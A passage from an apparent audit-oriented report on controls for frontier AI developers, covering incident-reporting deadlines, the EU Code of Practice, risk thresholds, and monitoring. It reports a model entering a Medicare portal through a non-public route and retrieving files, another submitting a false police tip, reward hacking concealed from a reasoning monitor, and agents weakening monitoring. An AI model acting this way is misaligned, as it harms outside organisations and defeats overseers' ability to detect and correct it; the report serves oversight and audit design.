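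COSO's example of spending limits, where bigger decisions need more senior approval, works badly for escalation. Senior approval makes sense for starting something risky, but if stopping also requires it, the model keeps running while staff look for the right executive. It would be better to let a duty engineer pause any run but only a senior officer restart it. False alarms would waste expensive computing time, but engineers routinely save a model's state during training and can usually resume from the last saved point, so a mistaken pause is much easier to undo than a break-in.

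An auditor can test this by asking the duty engineer to pause a small run on a Sunday. If the engineer has to phone three people first, the control has a design problem.

### What the legal deadlines add

Three US states set the deadlines that the catalogues lack:

| State | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
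| New York | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |

Levi and colleagues compare the 72-hour and 15-day limits for reporting incidents, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the start date for New York and Illinois. Only California's rule applies in December 2026. California's SB 53 also shortens the limit from 15 days to 24 hours when there is imminent danger to life. In Illinois, incident reporting starts a year before the independent audits do.

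The Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly starts the 72-hour reporting period when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The developer doesn't need to finish its investigation before reporting. The report only has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short, plain statement of what happened, and the developer can amend it later. The 24-hour warning goes to the appropriate authority for the danger, such as the police.

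Under this rule, a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never start the clock. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers:

- access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
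- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Crossing a capability threshold in a test is not a critical safety incident, so the 72-hour reporting deadline does not apply. The closest requirement is that the developer send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. That is slow for a model that staff may already be using.

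Illinois also sets deadlines for handling employees' concerns. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee every month on the investigation, and share concerns and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any whom the employee has accused. These intervals suit a misconduct investigation better than a report that a monitoring system is off today. The channel is also only for "covered" employees, whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents, so a billing engineer who notices something odd may not qualify. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

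An auditor can use the Act's notice requirement to investigate why a channel has no reports. A developer must either keep a notice of employees' rights on display or send every covered employee a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it. If half the acknowledgements are missing, the lack of reports is more likely to mean that employees don't know about the channel than that there are no problems.

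### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the model had trouble finding the figures and got into a Medicare statistics portal through a route not open to the public. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

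Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The model got into the portal run by Services Australia on 19 June. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach after looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the next afternoon, almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator found out nine days after the email was sent.

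Both detection and reporting failed. Detection took up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, and reporting took at least 29. The reporting failure is harder to excuse, because finding the right person to call at a government agency is easier than searching billions of runs.

Live monitoring would have shortened the first delay. OpenAI began its search only after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. ISO/IEC 42001's control on operation and monitoring, A.6.2.6, is the closest fit for live monitoring if the company applies it to models in training.

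The best control for the second delay is an escalation rule under COBIT's DSS02. The rule could classify any unauthorised access to a government system as a major incident and require a call to that government within 72 hours. If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, the warning would have come about 26 days earlier. The company would also need a list of contacts who answer at any hour. An auditor could ask for that list under COSO's principle 15 or COBIT's EDM05.

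In its first warning, sent by email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. Less than three weeks later, the company's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The discrepancy matters because the agency would want to change any exposed passwords immediately. Early reports often contain mistakes, so an auditor should check how quickly the developer corrects them and whether the corrections reach the people who received the original report.

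OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the access and acknowledged that the company "should have handled our response better". The state deadlines would probably not have helped, even if all of them had been in force, because the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and the public accounts don't describe the model deceiving OpenAI.

Australia may close this gap for itself. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that a government review recommended considering "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. The review also suggested exploring protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. The government has accepted the recommendations and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Information Age's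 *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government wants a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". None of this is law yet, and the length of any reporting deadline is undecided.

### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October.

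The delay was 81 days, almost the same as in the Medicare case, but the causes seem different. Mitchell (2026), citing TechCrunch, says in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, at least 62 of the 81 days were a failure to detect the tip and at most 19 were a failure to report it. The evidence is weaker than in the Medicare case because no parliament has published the emails.

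| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| The model acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| The developer knew | By 12 August | After 18 September, if Mitchell is right |
| The developer sent a warning | 10 September | 7 October |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |
| Main failure | Detection, then reporting | Detection |

Anthropic was already searching 481 million transcripts that summer because of the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says a first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. But a false tip is far less serious than a break-in, so Anthropic could find one in such a search and still report nothing of similar severity.

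A monitor that flagged every form a model submitted to an outside website could have caught the tip within hours. A.6.2.6 again fits best, and COBIT's test plan under BAI07.03 is the place to list the actions the model may take. Anthropic could also have anticipated the problem, because a model that acts on random web pages will eventually encounter a form it should not submit. An impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001's objective A.5 is meant to find such risks in advance.

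A channel for outside complaints, as in A.8.3, would not have helped here. The police had never seen the tip, so they could not complain about it, and Services Australia learned of its breach only from OpenAI's email. In cases like these, the developer may be the only one able to notice the problem.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company notified each government agency involved in this and similar cases, and briefed the White House. It describes the real-world impact as minimal, which seems right for a tip that went to spam. But a more convincing tip that named a real person could have gone unnoticed because of the same gap in monitoring.

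### An objective with a deadline

An auditor could use the following escalation objective for both cases:

**Within 72 hours of a model taking an unauthorised action against an outside organisation, someone there who can respond has confirmed that they received the developer's warning.**

The deadline runs from the time of the model's action, so a developer can't meet it by failing to look. The confirmation matters because an unread email in a public inbox doesn't protect anyone. The objective also sets no minimum level of harm, because a developer often can't tell from its own logs how much damage a model has done.

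An escalation control needs a definition of "unauthorised action". When OpenAI reviewed its models' activity in Australia, it found that four organisations were affected and that the models had behaved quite differently at each. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, for instance, attempts to get past access controls failed, and the data the model downloaded appears to have been public. A developer could class a failed attempt as a near miss and allow a week for the warning, provided it wrote the rule down beforehand.

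The strongest argument against starting the clock so early is that developers may avoid searching for old incidents, because every one they find is already a missed deadline. An auditor can reduce this incentive by treating a missed deadline as less serious if the developer found and disclosed the incident itself. The developer should also have a second limit for late discoveries, such as 24 hours from when it has good reason to believe the incident happened.

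To test the design, the auditor can stage an incident:

1. Set up a dummy website that belongs to an invented outside organisation.
2. Late on a Saturday, have a test model submit a form there that its instructions forbid.
3. Record when the monitoring system raises an alert, when the duty officer sees it and whether she can stop the model without asking anyone.
4. Record when the warning reaches the invented organisation, and whether it is accurate enough to act on.

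The duty officer should not know the date of the exercise in advance, but one senior manager should, to prevent a real call to the police.

To test operation, the auditor should again start from an independent source, such as network records of connections from training and test systems to the outside world, and not from the company's own incident log. The auditor takes a sample, looks for unauthorised actions and checks whether each is in the log. For every incident from either source, the auditor then notes when the model acted, when the first alert went off, when the duty officer knew and when the outside organisation confirmed the warning. A missing time counts against the company, even if staff remember making the call.

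## What do all three catalogues leave out?

An auditor can fix many weaknesses in the catalogues by making a control more specific, for instance by adding a 72-hour deadline to COBIT's incident rules, but some weaknesses need more than that. None of the catalogues limits how much catastrophic risk a developer may accept. COSO and COBIT measure risk against the company's own objectives, although outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. All three generally assume that the thing under control will not interfere with the controls. COBIT and ISO/IEC 42001 put the main decision just before release, by which time a model may have been running inside the company for months. A company's controls also cannot stop its competitors from taking risks.

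### The EU's code of practice

The closest thing to a catalogue for these problems is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts led the drafting, and AI companies, civil society groups and other experts commented on several drafts. The chapter sets out commitments for managing "systemic risks", broadly the severe risks that come with the most capable general-purpose models, and divides each commitment into numbered measures.

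Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act places binding duties on the companies that provide these models. A company can use the Code to show that it meets those duties, although following it is not conclusive proof. *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, reproduces a statement by the chairs of the drafting groups, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties on systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

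The European Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they didn't carry out every commitment in the first year, which ended in August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

An auditor could borrow from the Code even when auditing a developer that hasn't signed it. The experts' drafting process resembles the due process that accountants look for in suitable criteria. The wording is less suitable, because signatories often commit to "appropriate" or "adequate" measures, and two competent auditors could disagree about what either word requires. The measures that require a particular document, date or decision are the most usable.

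### How much risk is too much?

None of the three catalogues contains a limit on how much risk a developer may accept, so a developer could in principle accept a one-in-ten chance each year of causing a catastrophe without exceeding a limit in any of them.

An obvious defence of this gap is that no single risk threshold could suit every organisation that uses the catalogues. Deciding how many strangers' lives a company may put at risk also seems a matter for legislatures rather than for accountants and standards bodies. Both points explain why the catalogues set no threshold, but an auditor still has only the developer's own to work with.

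Ziosi and colleagues looked for better answers in other fields by comparing the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000 (for any organisation), ISO/IEC 23894 (for AI) and ISO 14971 (for medical devices). They excluded ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers how an organisation runs its processes overall, and risk management is only one part of that. Their findings are therefore not direct evidence about ISO/IEC 42001, although it also leaves the risk criteria to the organisation.

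According to the comparison, most thresholds describe a capability or a scenario in words. Nobody can tell, for example, whether a company's fourth level for biological weapons represents as much risk as its fourth level for automated AI research.

Aviation does much better, limiting catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 67 years to fly a billion hours. The limit applies to the harm itself, so engineers can use it for either an engine or a wing.

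A developer could attempt something similar for biological weapons. Suppose ten people a year use a model to try to build one, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If each person's chance without the model were 0.1%, the yearly chance would be about 1%. The hypothetical developer that set its threshold at 70% of the steps in a weapons test did not have to do this kind of calculation.

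Aviation has decades of accident records, but both inputs here are guesses, and an expert might put either one ten times higher or lower. Still, a developer that writes its guesses down gives the auditor something to challenge, and a company that saw a 10% yearly chance of an attack would find it hard to call the risk acceptable without explaining why.

Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's code partly fills this gap. It requires a signatory to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The signatory must also justify why keeping to those tiers makes the risk acceptable. It may estimate the risk in numbers or in words such as "moderate", so the code does not require a calculation like the one above.

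Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin, which has to allow for weak elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been. If a developer's limit is a 30% success rate on a test and its earlier results have typically been five points too low, it could add a five-point margin. A model that scores 26% would then count as over the limit.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies still decide how much risk is acceptable. But they can no longer adjust the limit just before a release. A signatory could still choose the 70% threshold, but it would have to defend the choice in a document it sends, unredacted, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The AI Office receives every signatory's framework, so it can see when one company's limit is much looser than the others'.

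### Harm to people outside the company

As Ziosi and colleagues explain, ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while ISO 14971 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. COSO and COBIT are closer to the first definition. A company that follows them asks what could stop it from achieving its goals, so a pathogen released on another continent matters only to the extent that it affects those goals.

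A catastrophe would affect them through lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers. But a company can lose only what it has, so if a developer worth $20 billion contributes to an attack that costs the public $200 billion, its shareholders can lose at most a tenth of that. A risk assessment based on the company's own losses would leave out the rest. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders bear these risks but have little ability to examine or contest the decisions behind them.

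COSO and COBIT allow a company to make public safety one of its objectives, and every other control must then serve that objective too. ISO/IEC 42001 goes further, because clause 6.1.4 requires an assessment of the effects on individuals and societies whatever the company's goals are.

Management can change an objective it has chosen. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The change may have been wise, and Anthropic made it openly. But an auditor using COSO the following month would have tested the company's controls against the new commitments and could have found them in order. ISO/IEC 42001 offers somewhat more protection because the company would still have to assess the effects on society, but management decides which effects are acceptable.

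Under the European Commission's code, part of the objective comes from outside the company. Its list of specified systemic risks applies to every signatory, so management can't remove one because it has become inconvenient. Signatories can still rewrite their own frameworks, subject to several conditions:

- Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why (Measure 1.3).
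- The AI Office must have the new text within five business days of the company confirming it (Measure 1.4).
- At least once every 12 months after a model goes on the market, the company must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has kept to it (Measure 1.3).

An auditor could test the first two conditions in a morning by comparing successive versions line by line and checking that the changelog mentions every promise that became weaker. A company could still weaken a promise under these conditions, but it would have to disclose the change. A stronger control would require the company to give its reasons before the change took effect, while the board or the regulator could still object.

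### When the model affects its own controls

Most of the controls in COBIT and ISO/IEC 42001 assume that the systems they cover will not try to disable them. Logs are expected to record what a system did, and tests to measure how well it works, without interference from the system.

An accountant might answer that financial controls were designed with dishonest people in mind. COSO has a principle on fraud, warns about managers who override controls, and calls for segregation of duties. A developer could treat a model like an employee it doesn't fully trust. The model would have no access to its own logs, could not approve its own work, and would need a person's permission to change a security setting.

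This is a strong reply, and developers should take the advice. Ziosi and colleagues describe a useful rule from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards. The rule ranks safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last. For an AI agent, the best option under this rule is a network on which the agent cannot reach the monitoring system. The next best is a monitor that raises an alarm when the agent reaches it, and the last is an instruction to stay away. Developers have already reported agents that weakened the monitoring meant to watch them.

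But a model differs from an employee in that training changes the model itself and can also change how well a control works on it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by editing a test so that broken code passes.

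Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| What Google measured | Change during training | What the figure would suggest on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% | Hacking has become much rarer |
| Features of solutions that tend to go with hacking | Up 26% | Hacking has become more common |
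| Share of hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% | The reasoning has become a less reliable record |

An auditor who saw only the first figure would have thought the company was doing well. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, every 1,000 hacks at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459, roughly four times as many.

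This run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. In a similar Google run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The model need not have planned to hide anything, since training that penalises the mention of shortcuts can remove the mentions without removing the shortcuts.

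Companies also use penalties to change staff behaviour, and a clerk who loses a bonus for admitting mistakes may stop admitting them. COSO's advice on incentives would help an auditor spot that problem, but it would not lead the auditor to ask the question that mattered here, which is whether the training process had access to the data the monitor relies on.

A monitor can also be less reliable than anyone realises when the model is released. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures the ability did not exist yet. An auditor should therefore ask the developer to retest its monitors when a new testing method appears, even if the model hasn't changed.

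The European Commission's code deals with this gap more directly than any of the catalogues. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for safeguards being circumvented, deactivated or subverted. Measure 5.1 lists defences against a model's ability to subvert its other safeguards, but only as an example of what a signatory might do. Measure 7.3 requires signatories to report the limitations of their safeguards, and gives the example of training on bad behaviour that makes future cases harder to identify, which is very close to what happened at Google.

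To test a monitor, an auditor can plant known misconduct in a set of recorded runs, including some in which the reasoning contains no sign of it, and count how many cases the monitor catches. The developer should repeat the test after each stage of training. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 planted cases before a stage and 60 afterwards, a fall in the number of alerts does not show that misconduct has fallen. The auditor also needs at least one measure that does not depend on the model's own account, such as whether the test files changed during the run.

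### Training and internal use

An AI model can act before it is approved for release. OpenAI's model got into the Australian Medicare portal during training and testing, long before any release committee would have considered it. A developer may also use an unreleased model to work on the company's code, including the code that trains the next model.

The catalogues do not exclude any of this. COBIT covers all the technology a company uses. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to development as well as deployment, and a developer could treat the first internal use of a model as a deployment under control A.6.2.5. Ziosi and colleagues also suggest that even a general-purpose model can have a clear purpose and setting inside a company. The developer knows which employees use the model, for what purpose and which systems it can reach. An impact assessment based on intended use may therefore work better for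 an internal coding agent than for the public version of the same model.

That reply works better for internal use than for training. Under COBIT, a training run would be a single approved change, but it lasts months while the model's abilities grow, and neither COBIT nor ISO/IEC 42001 specifies when to stop and reconsider that approval. Ziosi and colleagues found that general risk standards also rarely include early signs that trigger a deeper assessment, a method several developers already use.

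The European Commission's code supplies the missing decision points. Under Measure 1.2, a signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. It can define these trigger points by time, training computation, stage of development, who has access or what the model can reach. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue developing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are likely to become unacceptable soon, it must act before going further. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises this as a go/no-go decision on development, release and use.

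Suppose a developer sets triggers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the computation planned for a training run. At 50%, a quick test shows that the model has almost reached the threshold for cyberattacks. The developer now has to decide whether to add safeguards, restrict the model's network access or stop, with half of the planned computation remaining. Without the trigger, the developer might have discovered the problem only after training was complete and a launch date was set.

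The Code is weak on models that a developer keeps for its own staff. It requires a full risk assessment and a report to the AI Office before a model goes on the market, so a developer that kept its model in-house could argue that it had to do neither, unless the lighter tests indicated a need for the full assessment. Any report must at least describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

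Google's October report shows what a developer can examine at this stage. In its section on AI research and development, Google found no significant acceleration of the process as a whole. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved. An auditor would want Google to repeat that assessment at trigger points for the next model, because the findings could change well before the next public report.

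To test the control, the auditor can start a small dummy run with a trigger point an hour away. If the run continues past the trigger with no decision on file, the control doesn't work.

### Competition between developers

A developer with excellent controls may still take more risk than it would like, because it expects a less careful competitor to release a similar model anyway. The catalogues cover one organisation at a time, so none of them can prevent this.

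Each catalogue is written for a single organization and can't reasonably be expected to restrain that organization's competitors. Only governments or an agreement among developers can bind a whole industry. COSO does expect a company to notice important changes around it, so a competitor's release could at least prompt a new risk assessment.

Still, an auditor can examine how a developer responds to its competitors. Ziosi and colleagues note that OpenAI explicitly considers marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and that Microsoft's framework seems to rely on the same idea. This is a sensible way to think about one release, since a model that gives attackers nothing new probably adds little danger. But the result depends on the baseline, and a baseline set by what other companies have already released can keep rising.

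Suppose two developers each allow a release if it adds no more than 10% to the risk from the other's latest model. They take turns, and each uses the full allowance. After eight releases the risk is 1.1⁸ times its original level, or more than double, yet an auditor who checked each release against its developer's rule would have found nothing wrong. With a fixed baseline, such as the models available on a particular date, the second release would fail because it would bring the added risk to 21%.

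OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its safeguards after a competitor's release partly address this, because the company must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. An auditor would need to know whether "overall" refers to this year's risk or to the total since the first exception.

The European Commission's code reduces competitive pressure in another way, by applying the same commitments to every signatory. Measure 4.2 has no exception for a company whose competitor has already released a riskier model, although a signatory could try to write one into its own acceptance criteria. Signatories may also jointly forecast when models will reach the next risk tier, which could give them all the same warning.

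The Code makes one allowance for what others have done, by exempting a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But it also means that one company can lower the security required of others by publishing its weights.

The Code's effect on competition is limited by who signs it and how well the AI Office can check them.

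In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years. Two years is a long time between reviews, given that Anthropic has published nine versions of its own policy in less than three years.

### Adding the missing objectives

ISO/IEC 42001 offers a practical way to bring these ideas into an audit, because an organisation may add its own controls to those in Annex A. A developer could write an objective for each gap, add controls that meet it, and list them in its statement of applicability. If the certificate's scope covers the relevant models, the certifier can then check whether the developer carries out the controls. Customers and regulators could ask for particular additions, which would make them harder to drop later.

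Some of the objectives below are ready for use. An auditor can already check whether a decision came before a trigger point or whether the regulator received a new text. The objectives on acceptable risk and monitoring will need more work, because experts still disagree about how to estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe and how many planted cases a good monitor should catch. The developer would have to set those figures in advance and explain them.

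Two of the objectives are stricter than their sources. The Code lets a company change its framework before notifying the AI Office, and OpenAI's framework doesn't require an outsider to check OpenAI's claims about a competitor.

| Gap | Candidate control objective | Source to draw on |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on catastrophic risk | Before testing, the developer sets a measurable limit for each severe risk, includes a safety margin, and explains how likely and how serious the remaining harm could be | Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's code, and the recommendations of Ziosi and colleagues on risk criteria |
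| Harm to outsiders | The developer weakens a safety commitment only after its board has approved published reasons and the regulator has received the new text | Measures 1.3 and 1.4 of the Code |
| Models that affect their own controls | No model can alter a control on itself or the records of that control, and monitors still catch an agreed share of planted misconduct after each stage of training | Measures 4.1, 5.1 and 7.3 of the Code, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon |
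| Training and internal use | Training or internal use continues past a trigger point only after an authorised person has accepted the risk in writing | Measures 1.2 and 4.2 of the Code |
| Competition between developers | The developer measures added risk from a fixed baseline, and an outside reviewer checks any claim that a competitor's model justifies weaker safeguards | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the advice of Ziosi and colleagues to define the baseline |
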